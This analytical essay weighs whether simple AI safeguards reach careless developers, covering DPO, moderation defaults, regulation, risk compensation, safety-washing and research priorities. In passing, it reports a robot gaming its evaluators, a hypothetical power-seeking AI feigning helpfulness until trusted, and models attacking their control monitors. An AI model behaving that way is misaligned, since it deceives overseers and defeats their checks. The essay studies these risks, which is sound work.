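Marking is much less common among companies that build on other people's models. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) examined 50 systems that generate images and found machine-readable marks in 19. Nearly all of the ten systems from end-to-end providers, which build both the model and the product, marked their images, compared with roughly ten of the other forty. Some of the unmarked systems may have lost a mark that the original model's code would have added, while others may have started from a model that never had one.

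### Did simplicity spread preference training?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is much easier to use than the older process, RLHF. With RLHF, the developer first trains a separate reward model on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, then runs reinforcement learning. Each stage can go wrong, and the developer has to keep several models running at once.

DPO, which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, needs no reward model and no reinforcement learning. The developer trains directly on the pairs by minimising

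loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(better) / p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) / p₀(worse)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely the model must stay to the copy. The loss falls as p/p₀ for the better answer rises relative to p/p₀ for the worse one. In practice, training this way is little harder than ordinary fine-tuning, and a small team can download the answer pairs instead of collecting them.

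The method spread quickly. Hugging Face used it in 2023 for a small chat model called Zephyr, Meta used it for Llama 3 in 2024, and popular fine-tuning libraries now include it. These examples don't show how common the method is, but they fit the view that simplicity drives adoption.

Developers did not necessarily want DPO for safety. Zephyr's developers removed safety-related material from their training data because the model then scored better on MT-Bench and seemed more helpful. They warned that the model was likely to produce problematic text when asked. DPO trains a model toward whatever preferences its training pairs contain, including a preference for fewer refusals.

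Some people do use it for safety. One derivative that Han and Takahashi tested, Aegis-SFT-DPO, was trained partly on content-safety data but was still much less safe than Meta's own safety-trained version, evidently because a simple algorithm could not replace Meta's data and repeated testing.

### What tools and services do in 2026

Fine-tuning libraries generally train on whatever data the developer supplies, so safety examples are included only if someone adds them. SafeTune's remedies help only developers who look for them. Mixing in safety examples automatically would suit a hurried developer, but it is still mostly a proposal.

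Among hosted services, by contrast, the language-model company Cohere keeps a safety mode on by default, as described in its *safety modes*. The standard setting rejects harmful or illegal suggestions but allows a wide range of creative and educational uses, and a stricter one avoids all sensitive topics. When a developer connects the model to tools or documents, the standard setting applies regardless of which one the developer chose. A careless developer therefore can't end up with less protection, but a careful one can't use the stricter setting either.

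Mistral leaves more to its customers. Its *Moderation & Guardrailing* page describes filters that developers have to declare in their own code, so a developer who never reads the page gets none of them. Developers can choose which kinds of content to block, how readily to block them, and whether requests should go through if the filter fails. This suits a bank that wants to allow financial advice and block every other listed category. The filters check what the user writes but not what the model answers.

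Mistral's system has one useful default. If a developer attaches filters to an agent, every conversation with that agent inherits them unless a later request overrides them. One careful person in a company could therefore set up the agent and protect the work of colleagues who know nothing about filters.

Developers who run models themselves can add a free classifier such as Shieldstral. According to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026), it runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory and accepts rules in plain language. That removes much of the need for money and expertise, but developers still have to connect the classifier to their product. Download figures would not show how many do, because a download could come from a company that checks every message, a student who tried the classifier once, or an automatic system that fetches a new copy every night. Download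 figures for free safety-testing tools have the same problem.

OpenAI seems to have built safeguards into its fine-tuning service. These went further than any of the others because customers could not leave them out.

### What the law requires of small developers

Defaults matter most where developers have no legal duties, and small developers have few. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who provides a system for generating text, images, audio or video, including small companies and providers of open-source systems, to mark the output so that software can detect it. The Act's duties for makers of general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation and summarising the training data, rarely apply to people who modify one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a modifier normally takes on those duties only after using more than a third as much computing power as the original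 training, and then only for the modification. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and applies its heaviest duties only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. So a three-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight model for European customers may have to mark the model's output, but neither law generally requires it to check whether the model still refuses to help with a weapon, unless its product falls under special rules such as the EU's for hiring.

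### When a default lasts

A default safeguard seems to last when developers notice no downside to leaving it on. Safetensors was faster than the format it replaced, whereas Llama 2's prompt and Stable Diffusion's checker interfered with ordinary work. Accuracy therefore matters more for a default safeguard than for an opt-in one, because people who never asked for it have little patience with its mistakes. A narrow filter that is almost never wrong may protect more people than a broad one that most developers soon remove.

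To stay on, a new default also has to let existing work keep running. Hugging Face waited until users could read the new files and let them keep the old ones. PyTorch's change broke enough models that other maintainers reversed it for their users. Someone also has to keep the default on in each new version and derivative. A hosting company can do this for every model on its site, but the author of a free library can't do it in other people's copies of the code.

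Safetensors is the strongest case but may also be the least representative. It protects the person who loads the file from an attack on their own computer, so even a careless developer has a selfish reason to keep it. A refusal mostly protects someone else and gives the developer fewer answers. None of the cases about model behaviour includes a count of how many developers left the safeguard on, and the evidence that people switched it off comes largely from forum posts, a textbook and companies' own notices.

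A hosting company could measure fairly cheaply whether default safeguards stay on. It could add a small set of safety examples by default to half of all new fine-tuning projects, offer the same set as an option to the other half, and record who changed the setting. It could then test the finished models in both groups to see whether the default made them safer.

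## Can a cheap safeguard make a careless developer more dangerous?

A safeguard that reaches thousands of developers and remains enabled could still do harm if it encourages some of them to take risks they would otherwise avoid. A developer might trust a weak filter too much, or might correctly judge that the filter makes a release worthwhile for the company, even though the release is still not worth the risk for everyone else.

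Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe both problems in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, their advice to governments and foundations on which alignment work to support. They expect the work to be very beneficial overall if its backers guard against side effects.

### A false sense of security

Developers can be wrong about whether a safeguard works. Guest and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects but instead learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, which fooled the people judging it. A language model can likewise pass a refusal test and still be vulnerable to a jailbreak that nobody tried during testing.

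A safeguard can also work but cover less than the developer assumes. In a hypothetical example from the same paper, a company trains a model not to advise on using viruses as weapons and doesn't realise that the model will still advise on other pathogens. Stable Diffusion's safety checker left a similar gap because it didn't check for violence.

The public can be misled too. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make its Bing chatbot less blatantly misaligned. They suggest that it may have been good for the world that Microsoft didn't, because the chatbot drew attention to the problem without doing much harm, and RLHF might not work on more capable systems.

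Careless developers are especially likely to overrate a safeguard because many never test it. But this mistake does damage only if it changes what the developer does. The three-person company that loosened its data filter was going to release its model anyway, so its false confidence matters only if it leads the company to drop another precaution.

### The dangerous valley

The second problem can arise even when the developer knows the risk exactly. Suppose that releasing a system earns its developer 1 and benefits society as a whole by 3. An accident would harm the developer by 10 and society by 100. If p is the chance of an accident, the expected gain from a release is 1 − 10p for the developer and 3 − 100p for society.

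| Chance of an accident | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | −17 |
| 8% | +0.2 | −5 |
| 2% | +0.8 | +1 |

At a 20% risk, a self-interested developer doesn't release the system, and nobody is hurt. If a new safeguard cuts the risk to 8%, the developer releases the system, and society expects to lose 5. Everyone gains from a release only when the risk is below 3%. Guest and colleagues use the term "dangerous valley" for the range where the developer gains from a release but society loses, which in this example is from 3% to 10%.

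The safeguard makes things worse only because the developer would not have released the system without it. If another developer would have released the system at a 20% risk anyway, perhaps because it never estimated the risk, the same safeguard cuts society's expected loss from 17 to 5. With these numbers, the safeguard does more good than harm if at least 30% of developers would have released anyway. The objection therefore applies much more to hesitant developers than to the least careful ones.

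Weak safeguards also push fewer developers into the valley than strong ones might. A method that cuts risk by a fifth changes a developer's decision only if the original risk was between 10% and 12.5%. A developer facing a 20% risk would still hold back, because the method would lower it only to 16%.

Some developers, however, are both hesitant and careless. A hospital might hold back a chatbot because nobody there can test it, then find a free safeguard and install it badly. Suppose the real risk falls from 20% to 15%, but the hospital believes it has fallen to 5% and releases the chatbot. The expected loss is then 12 for society and 0.5 for the hospital. This is probably the most serious version of the objection for simple methods, because they are meant for people who lack the skill to check them. It applies to developers who lack the resources to be careful, but hardly at all to those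 who don't care about safety.

### Spending safety on speed

Developers can also respond to a safeguard by building something more powerful or deploying it more widely. Economists call this risk compensation. In the best-known example, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Many later studies, of driving and other activities, have found little or no such effect.

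*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out how large the effect could be for a single AI developer. The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it is deployed, to maximise

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

The first part is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which rises with the amount of safety work, S. The second part is what the developer gains if there is no catastrophe. It depends on k, which measures how much the developer prefers life without AI to a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or zero if S is smaller than k. If k is zero, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is always about 37%, because the developer offsets every safety improvement. If k is positive, more safety work makes a catastrophe more likely.

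This alarming result assumes that the developer can always gain more by pushing C higher, which the essay acknowledges is a serious restriction. Suppose instead that k is 1 and C can't go above 3:

| Safety work, S | Developer's choice, C | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 8 | 3 | 31% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

Safety work backfires until the developer reaches its limit, and after that it only helps. A developer that ignores danger is at its limit from the start, so safety work doesn't make it more dangerous.

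Competition can make the effect stronger. In a model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and others, companies race to build a powerful technology, and a company that accepts more risk gets a more capable system. A safety breakthrough lowers the risk at every level of performance. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that companies may use the breakthrough to outdo their rivals, which can cancel the entire safety benefit.

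Suppose a company can develop AI slowly, at medium speed or fast, with accident risks of 4%, 8% and 16%, and a breakthrough halves all three. A company that was willing to accept an 8% risk can now go fast instead of at medium speed, which keeps its risk at 8% and completely offsets the safety gain. If it speeds up only enough to bring its risk to 6%, the offset is partial. A company that was already going fast can't speed up, so its risk falls from 16% to 8%. Modeling Cooperation therefore suggests that safety improvements may be most useful when companies are not safety-conscious. In this model a breakthrough can even raise the total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that are highly unlikely to hold in practice.

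*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that safer technology can make a disaster more likely in a race between two hostile states. Each state can deploy the most powerful technology it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. A disaster hurts both states more than losing the race would. In one example, both states always deploy their most powerful technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above that, the state that is behind may wait. Reducing the risk per attempt from just above 17% to just below it therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Large enough improvements still reduce the overall risk, as does any improvement if both states were already deploying their most powerful technology.

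How much companies speed up should also depend on what a small lead is worth. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage in performance greatly improves the chance of winning.

A close race may also lead hesitant and reckless developers to behave alike. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) models a contest in which tighter restrictions make a technology safer but less useful for winning. In every stable outcome where nobody chooses at random, all the players adopt the same level of restriction, even if they care about safety to different degrees. If AI companies behave like this, a safeguard could not make the careless ones safer while leaving the careful ones as they were, because everyone would either speed up or already be at the limit.

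### Leaving safety to someone else

A safeguard can also lead a different developer to do less about safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a theoretical model in which one company builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist fine-tunes it. Both earn more when the finished product is safer, and each additional point of safety costs more than the last.

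As a simple example using their formulas, suppose each party earns $1 million for every point of safety in the finished product, and adding x points costs x²/10 million dollars. Without regulation, each adds 5 points and the product scores 10. The government then requires the specialist's product to score at least 9. The original developer can now add nothing, because the law forces the specialist to supply all 9 points. The specialist still takes part because it earns $9 million and spends $8.1 million. The original developer's profit rises from $7.5 million to $9 million, while the product's safety score falls from 10 to 9.

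Requiring the original developer to add at least 5 points prevents this. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable rules for both parties can produce safer products than regulating only one. Their model is about legal requirements, but a free repair for fine-tuned models could similarly reduce safety if original developers used it as an excuse to neglect built-in safeguards. This wouldn't apply to a developer that was already doing no safety work.

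*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a 2026 forum post, applies similar reasoning to outside researchers. If they supply safety work that a company would have paid for anyway, the company can spend the money on racing faster. Better safeguards also reduce visible accidents, which leaves companies and governments under less pressure to act. The post recommends that companies not yet adopt some techniques for containing AI systems, so that warning signs can appear while the systems are still too weak to take over.

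That recommendation is hard to accept because it would leave people exposed to accidents in the hope that governments respond well. It also makes least sense for small developers, since an accident in an obscure product may hurt its users without anyone else noticing.

### Evidence from a simulated race

No study seems to measure whether AI developers take more risks after adopting a safeguard. The nearest evidence comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), in which 338 people recruited online ran imaginary companies that raced in pairs. In each round, a player chose between safe development, which moved the company forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more right away. A race lasted at least five rounds, and the company ahead at the end won a prize.

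Unsafe choices gave the winner a chance of losing everything they had earned. For a player who always chose unsafe development, that chance was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If people respond to lower risk by choosing speed over safety, the 60% group should have played less safely than the 90% group, but Fernández Domingos and Han found no significant difference. Unsafe play was more common in the 10% group, which they added later, so a very large reduction in risk might still encourage recklessness.

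Competitors' behaviour seemed to matter more. Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival did, and those who were behind tended to take more risks than those ahead. If real companies are similar, a safeguard that takes months to apply could push a developer into cutting corners elsewhere, while a quick one would not. This counts in favour of quick safeguards. But these patterns come from analyses the researchers had not planned, and the players were not AI developers. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI accident could hurt many other people.

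A safeguard can tempt developers to go ahead only if they are holding back, so it also matters whether real developers are. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubted that anyone was showing much restraint. The essay's author largely agreed but thought there was a good chance this would change as systems became more powerful. By 2026 some developers were showing restraint. For example, Anthropic limited its release of Mythos, and Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai evidently cares about danger to some degree, so a safeguard that looked good enough might have shortened its delay.

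### Safety for show

A company can adopt a safeguard mainly to look responsible. Guest and colleagues call this safety-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. It may improve the company's reputation or help it avoid regulation and boycotts. They note that work that only looks helpful may be easier or cheaper than work that helps, and that such work makes it harder for the public to reward companies that make a real effort. Companies under pressure from regulators or angry staff are also tempted to adopt safeguards for appearance.

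Making a safeguard easier to adopt can make it harder for buyers to identify careful developers. Imagine 100 companies selling chatbots to schools, of which 20 are careful. All the careful companies and 5 of the others use and advertise a demanding safety method, so a school that picks one of these 25 at random has an 80% chance of getting a careful one. Someone then publishes a version that takes an afternoon to install, all 100 companies advertise it, and the school's chance falls to 20%. The careless companies' chatbots may be somewhat safer than before, but the advertising no longer helps the school tell the companies apart.

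A careless company could also use the safeguard as an excuse. After an accident, it could say it had used a recognised method, even if it had installed the method wrongly or the method was never meant to prevent that kind of accident.

### Labels, tests and liability

Guest and colleagues recommend that researchers state which hazards a method addresses and whether they expect it to keep working on more capable systems. For a set of safety examples, researchers might usefully write that it improves refusals of openly malicious requests but has not been shown to stop jailbreaks or protect a model after further fine-tuning. They have to write this only once. Many careless developers will not read it, but customers, journalists and courts can, so developers will find it harder to use the method as an excuse.

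Independent testing does more for a developer that is hesitant but unskilled. If the hospital learned from an outside test that its risk was 15% rather than 5%, it would not release its chatbot. Guest and colleagues favour external auditors partly because they have less incentive than the developer to conclude that a system is safe. They also want outside experts to assess companies' safety claims in public, praising good work as well as criticising bad. Most small companies couldn't afford a full audit, so they would need a cheap standard test, ideally one that a hosting service ran automatically.

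Developers should also keep the ability to withdraw or change a system they have misjudged. A company loses that ability when it publishes the weights, so a safeguard that encourages publication is riskier than one that encourages offering the system as an online service.

Better information doesn't remove the dangerous valley, because a developer that knows the risk is 8% still profits from the release. To remove it, the developer would have to bear more of the damage. In the worked example, a developer that had to pay about 33 for an accident instead of 10 would not release anything with a risk above 3%. But a three-person company could not pay for a large accident, so liability might not deter it. Guest and colleagues suggest licences for high-risk systems, which would let a regulator block a release before any damage occurred.

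The design of a safeguard also affects how much risk developers take. A protection can't lead a developer to take extra risks if the developer doesn't know about it, so *Notes on risk compensation* favours safety improvements that developers underestimate. Safeguards that are on by default are often of this kind. For example, OpenAI's fine-tuning customers seem to have received protection without asking for it, so it gave them little reason to attempt anything more dangerous. A prominent badge on the finished product, which they could advertise, would give them more reason.

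## Does this work take effort away from the frontier leaders?

Even a safeguard that careless developers adopt, leave on and don't treat as permission to take bigger risks has a cost, because somebody spent months building it. That person might otherwise have worked on the safety of the most capable models. The organisations that specialise in technical AI safety probably employed fewer than a thousand people in 2025. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, list a shortage of skilled researchers among the main obstacles to progress. (This is Joe O'Brien of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, not Kyle O'Brien, who led the work on filtering biothreat data.)

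### The case for staying with the leaders

A method simple enough for any developer to use may not work where failure would do the most harm. Karnofsky generally favours measures that take little effort, but he describes the hardest case for them in his 80,000 Hours interview. An AI that wanted power might do best by being as helpful and harmless as possible until people had put it in charge of nearly everything. Such a model would pass any refusal test, and training it on a file of safety examples would probably not change its aims.

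Methods designed for untrustworthy models may not stay simple either. AI control limits the harm a model can do even if it is working against its developer, for example by having a second model monitor it. A commenter on Redwood Research's 2026 post about safety trade-offs pointed out that a model with good hacking skills can attack the monitor too. The commenter wanted a set of cheap control techniques that any company could adopt, but feared that better hacking would remove much of the benefit.

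Some of the most important work also seems too big for a small team. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked 53 experts to rate research areas on their importance and on how much a further $10 million would achieve over two years. The experts rated eight areas as highly important but out of reach with that funding. All eight involve either security engineering, such as controlling access to a model's weights, or a deep understanding of how models work internally. These areas probably need large teams for several years, and people can't join those teams while they are building a simple filter for small labs.

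Some people go further and think safety has a threshold, so a developer who does half of what is necessary is hardly safer than one who does nothing. On this view, if a company needs a hundred measures, persuading its rivals to adopt two easy ones achieves almost nothing. Wiblin associates this pessimism with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Karnofsky says he has tried hard to understand the view and failed. He thinks an AI could have some bad aims, as people do, without trying to take over the world.

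The objection is strongest for loss of control, where the leader is the main danger at first, and much weaker for misuse. The threshold view also counts against the leaders' own safety work. If half-measures are worthless, most of what they do now is worthless too, and the researcher might do better to campaign for a halt.

### Invent, cheapen, export

The main reply is that the two kinds of work complement each other. A leader invents a method on its own models, makes it practical enough to use without losing customers, and then encourages other companies to adopt it. Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that the worst frontier AI might decide the outcome whatever Anthropic did. Karnofsky agreed that this would be largely true if good methods stayed inside the company that invented them, but he hopes they will spread.

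Karnofsky says he enjoys the middle step most. Someone tries an idea that would make the company safer, finds a hundred ways in which it breaks or costs more than expected, and fixes them all. His example is Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic built to make its models much harder to jailbreak. Getting them to work at all took a good deal of effort, and making them cheap and practical took even more. He compares this to solar power, which needed years of subsidised research before it could compete with coal on its merits.

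If the process works like that, a researcher who moves from inventing a method to simplifying it still helps the leaders, because the simpler method costs less to run. It also gives other companies something they might use.

A technique that is practical for Anthropic is not always practical for smaller developers. An engineer could halve the computing a classifier needs and still leave it unusable for a three-person company that needs data, tests and sensible settings supplied. Supplying these is the last stage of exporting a technique, and it does compete for people's time. A busy leader is most likely to skip this stage because it gains little from it.

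Karnofsky isn't neutral, since he works at Anthropic and is married to its president and cofounder. Wiblin put the family's stake in the company at tens of millions of dollars, conceivably hundreds of millions. Karnofsky says he doesn't care about money, but that people should still consider his incentives and not simply trust him. The stake is relevant because his argument for exporting safety methods also supports a safety-minded company staying in the race.

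### What cage-free eggs can teach

Karnofsky's model for exporting comes from farm animal welfare. Before joining Anthropic, he ran Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker. When it became interested in farm animals, many campaigners were handing out leaflets about veganism or staging protests with fake blood, and they probably hoped for an eventual ban on factory farming. Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard, who wanted to put pressure on companies instead. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to pledge to buy only cage-free eggs. Sometimes ten protesters were enough, because the change would cost a company less than the bad publicity. Once a few companies had agreed, others followed quickly.

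Karnofsky roughly estimates that companies have kept about half of these pledges, perhaps more. Campaigners have gone back to protest against some of the companies that didn't. He still considers this the most successful programme Open Philanthropy had. He accepts that the aim was to improve the situation, not fix it, and he thinks AI will need government rules before the risk is low.

The campaign depended on somebody having worked out what to ask for. Karnofsky thinks this is the neglected job in AI, where people talk about pressing companies from inside or outside but too few work out which cheap measures would make a company much safer. He suspects that in AI more of the effort would go into this job, and less into protest, than in animal welfare, because AI companies already compete for staff by saying they care about safety.

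The comparison is weakest on the value of partial success. If companies keep half their egg pledges, roughly half the hens benefit, but a criminal can avoid misuse protections adopted by only half of AI developers by using another developer's model. The comparison works better for everyday harms, which add up across products as hens do across farms.

It is also much easier to see whether a hen is in a cage than whether a company has trained its model carefully. And a cage-free barn will still be cage-free next year, but a safeguard that works on this year's model may not work on the next.

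Karnofsky conceded that AI companies are bigger than food companies and probably more willing to ignore protests. Wiblin brought up xAI, whose Grok model had recently started to identify as Hitler. The press covered it widely, and xAI kept hiring. Karnofsky replied that xAI does take some safety measures and that some food companies never made pledges either.

Small developers are harder still to embarrass. Few people have heard of the three-person company, and no campaign could target everyone who fine-tunes a model. The egg campaigners went to the grocers and restaurants that bought the eggs, instead of to every farm, and left those buyers to deal with the farms. The closest equivalents in AI are the companies that host models and the large customers that buy them. A hosting company that agreed to test every new derivative would reach thousands of developers who would never have signed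 a pledge.

### Where a safety researcher should work

In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris advises responsible companies that are behind an irresponsible leader to produce research the leader can import. If companies are in that position and follow his advice, work on simple, exportable methods helps make the frontier leader safer, so it doesn't take effort away from the leader.

Knowing when this applies is difficult. One commenter found it hard to imagine a company yielding to a leader it considered irresponsible, and pointed out that companies keep some of their most important capabilities secret. A company that is six months behind may believe it is level with the leader. It would then keep its researchers on its own models when their work would do more good elsewhere. Another commenter noted that an irresponsible company might distrust outside research, though it might also stop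 its own staff from publishing evidence of danger.

Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, because so many people there would try to put reasonable safety measures in place that one more person adds much less. It may still be a good place to do research that other developers can use.

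Karnofsky gives nearly the opposite advice about numbers. He would send eight or nine of every ten talented people who care about safety to the most responsible company they can find, and one or two to the others. He thinks people do better work among colleagues who share their aims. If most safety-minded people went to the worst companies, careful companies would lose their advantage in recruiting, which is one of the few rewards they get. He also says a company tends to move its other employees into the jobs of safety staff who leave, so an outsider who joins may only fill a post that someone else would have filled.

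The last point is good, but it assumes that the replacement would be about as useful. Shlegeris's ten people matter because they worry about misaligned AI and their colleagues don't. A method developed elsewhere needs someone inside the company to implement it, so Wiblin's compromise seems sensible. He would make sure that every company has at least a few people who would adopt a method that takes few resources, and let the rest go where they work best.

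### Cheaper methods or bigger sacrifices

In 2026, Shlegeris shifted towards asking companies for bigger sacrifices. He wrote in the Redwood Research post that he was "less into this theory of change", in which a few insiders quietly put easy-to-adopt techniques in place. He still thinks such techniques are reasonably likely to be an important source of protection, and that anyone designing a technique should care whether it is inconvenient.

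Part of Shlegeris's reason is that he worries about one of his own habits. Safety researchers used to annoy AI companies with impractical suggestions, and he found it good discipline to imagine himself in the company's position. He now fears this biased him towards finding the best thing to do with very little influence, rather than looking for ways to gain more.

A researcher could also produce evidence that persuades a company to spend more on safety, instead of developing a demanding method for the leader or a simple one for everyone else. If this works, the company can adopt demanding methods that it would once have refused, so simplicity matters less for that company.

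This kind of persuasion suits large companies, which have valuable employees who can threaten to leave and governments watching them. It is much less useful with hobbyists and small labs, which can't spend money they don't have. Shlegeris's change of mind therefore weakens the case for designing cheap methods for careless leaders more than the case for designing them for hobbyists and small labs.

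### Who would do the work anyway

A researcher adds little by doing work that a company would have paid for anyway. Guest and colleagues therefore advise governments and foundations to back the alignment work that reduces the most risk for each gain in usefulness, since companies already have good reason to make their products useful. Rinehart (2026) argues more optimistically in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* that competition to release new models has itself created powerful incentives to build better alignment tools.

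That is true of the parts that customers want. Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. A tester who posed as an anti-AI radical got it to suggest assassinating specific leaders in the field, whom it named. OpenAI never meant to release that version and went on to train it to be harmless. A company with less to lose could stop after the helpfulness training.

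*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 technical safety papers published by the frontier leaders Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Fifty were about improving human feedback or understanding models' internal workings. Two were about unlearning (making a model worse at dangerous tasks), and none were about AI control. Delaney, Guest and Williams expected company interest to grow little in three areas: building small examples of misaligned models to study, safety among several interacting AI systems, and designs that are safe from the start.

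The count leaves out the companies' unpublished research and is more than two years old. It also sorts papers by topic, so it doesn't measure how many of the methods a small lab could use. There seems to be no public figure for 2025 or 2026 that divides safety research or its funding between the leaders' models and open-weight ones.

The closest evidence comes from Casper and colleagues, who say that research on safety tools specific to open-weight models is limited. A researcher who takes it up runs a high risk of failure for little reward. None of the paper's 22 authors lists a frontier leader as an affiliation. Most are from universities, nonprofits and Britain's AI Security Institute, and one is from Hugging Face. One paper is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that people outside the leading companies do most of this work.

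Many of those people couldn't easily switch. Delaney and colleagues note that the largest models are sometimes out of academics' reach, and O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues recommend subsidised access partly for that reason. Outsiders can study the internals of open-weight models. After DeepSeek published R1's weights, for example, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. A doctoral student who studies how fine-tuning weakens refusals would probably not otherwise be securing Anthropic's weights. Even so, some major open-weight developers put legal or technical obstacles in the way of good-faith testers.

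The objection is stronger for people who could do either kind of work. An engineer whom a leading company would hire, or a foundation deciding between two grants, gives up one option by choosing the other.

### What has moved between companies

Complementarity depends on safety methods spreading from one developer to another. RLHF is the best example of a method that has spread, and Karnofsky adds constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. He acknowledges the objection that both spread because they made products more useful. If so, they are poor evidence about whether methods without that benefit would spread.

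Safety frameworks are a better test because customers don't notice them. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Frameworks have spread only partway. The four companies without one in the Future of Life Institute's index were all followers, and xAI had one but still scored badly on risk assessment. A company can copy another's framework more easily than the staff and testing behind it.

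Leading companies also adopt some methods developed elsewhere, as Meta did with DPO. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed-model companies often adopt techniques and safety practices developed on open-weight models, and advances in closed models often inform open research. Work on making safeguards survive fine-tuning could also help leaders that sell fine-tuning as a service.

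Bengio and colleagues report that such techniques, including data filtering, are beginning to appear in major releases such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. They say that nobody knows how well these measures prevent misuse in practice. Developers behind the frontier have built some tools of their own, including Qwen3Guard, a safety filter that Alibaba released alongside its open-weight models.

### When a researcher should switch

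The choice for one further team of researchers comes down to four numbers for each kind of work:

risk removed = danger × adoption × effect × share nobody else would have done

Danger is the chance of catastrophe from a group of developers, in percentage points. Adoption is the share of that danger that comes from developers who would use the method, and effect is how much of their risk the method removes. The danger figures below come from the earlier example of one leader and three followers, with the developers' risks added together. The other figures are invented.

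| | Leader's models | Followers' models |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | 5 points | 30 points |
| Adoption | 90% | 20% |
| Effect | 2% | 1% |
| Share nobody else would have done | 50% | 80% |
| **Risk removed** | **0.045 points** | **0.048 points** |

The followers account for six times as much danger as the leader, but the two choices are almost equally good. If adoption among followers were 10% instead of 20%, staying with the leader would be the better choice for the team.

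The result depends most on whether followers copy the leader's method. If those responsible for a tenth of the followers' danger copy it and get the same effect, the team's work on the leader removes 0.075 points instead of 0.045. Karnofsky's case for working at a leading company depends on this extra reduction. Without it, the team in the table should switch to working on the followers.

The choice also depends on which models the team is better placed to work on. A university group with no access to the leader's models might be only a quarter as effective on them. It would then remove about 0.011 points by working on the leader and 0.048 by working on the followers. A team that has spent years inside a leading company might be half as effective on followers' models, and should keep working on the leader's.

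These figures apply only to the next team to move. That team will probably do the easiest work, so the one after it will achieve less. If the second team's effect on followers' models were 0.9% instead of 1%, it would remove 0.043 points and should stay with the leader. The case for moving one team therefore doesn't extend to moving half the field.

Nobody has measured most of these quantities. The survey by O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues comes closest to measuring the effect of extra work, but as few as three experts rated some of the areas. The experts also estimated how much harm a solution would prevent once somebody had implemented it. This assumes full adoption, which is the most uncertain quantity for careless developers. There are no good figures for how the danger divides between leaders and followers, or for how much of a given project someone else would have done anyway.

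The rate of export is also unknown, but researchers could estimate it by checking followers' public technical reports and code for the safety methods that leading companies published in 2023 and 2024. They would miss any method that a follower used without mentioning it, so the estimate would be a minimum. A rate of a few per cent would be enough to change which side comes out ahead in the table.
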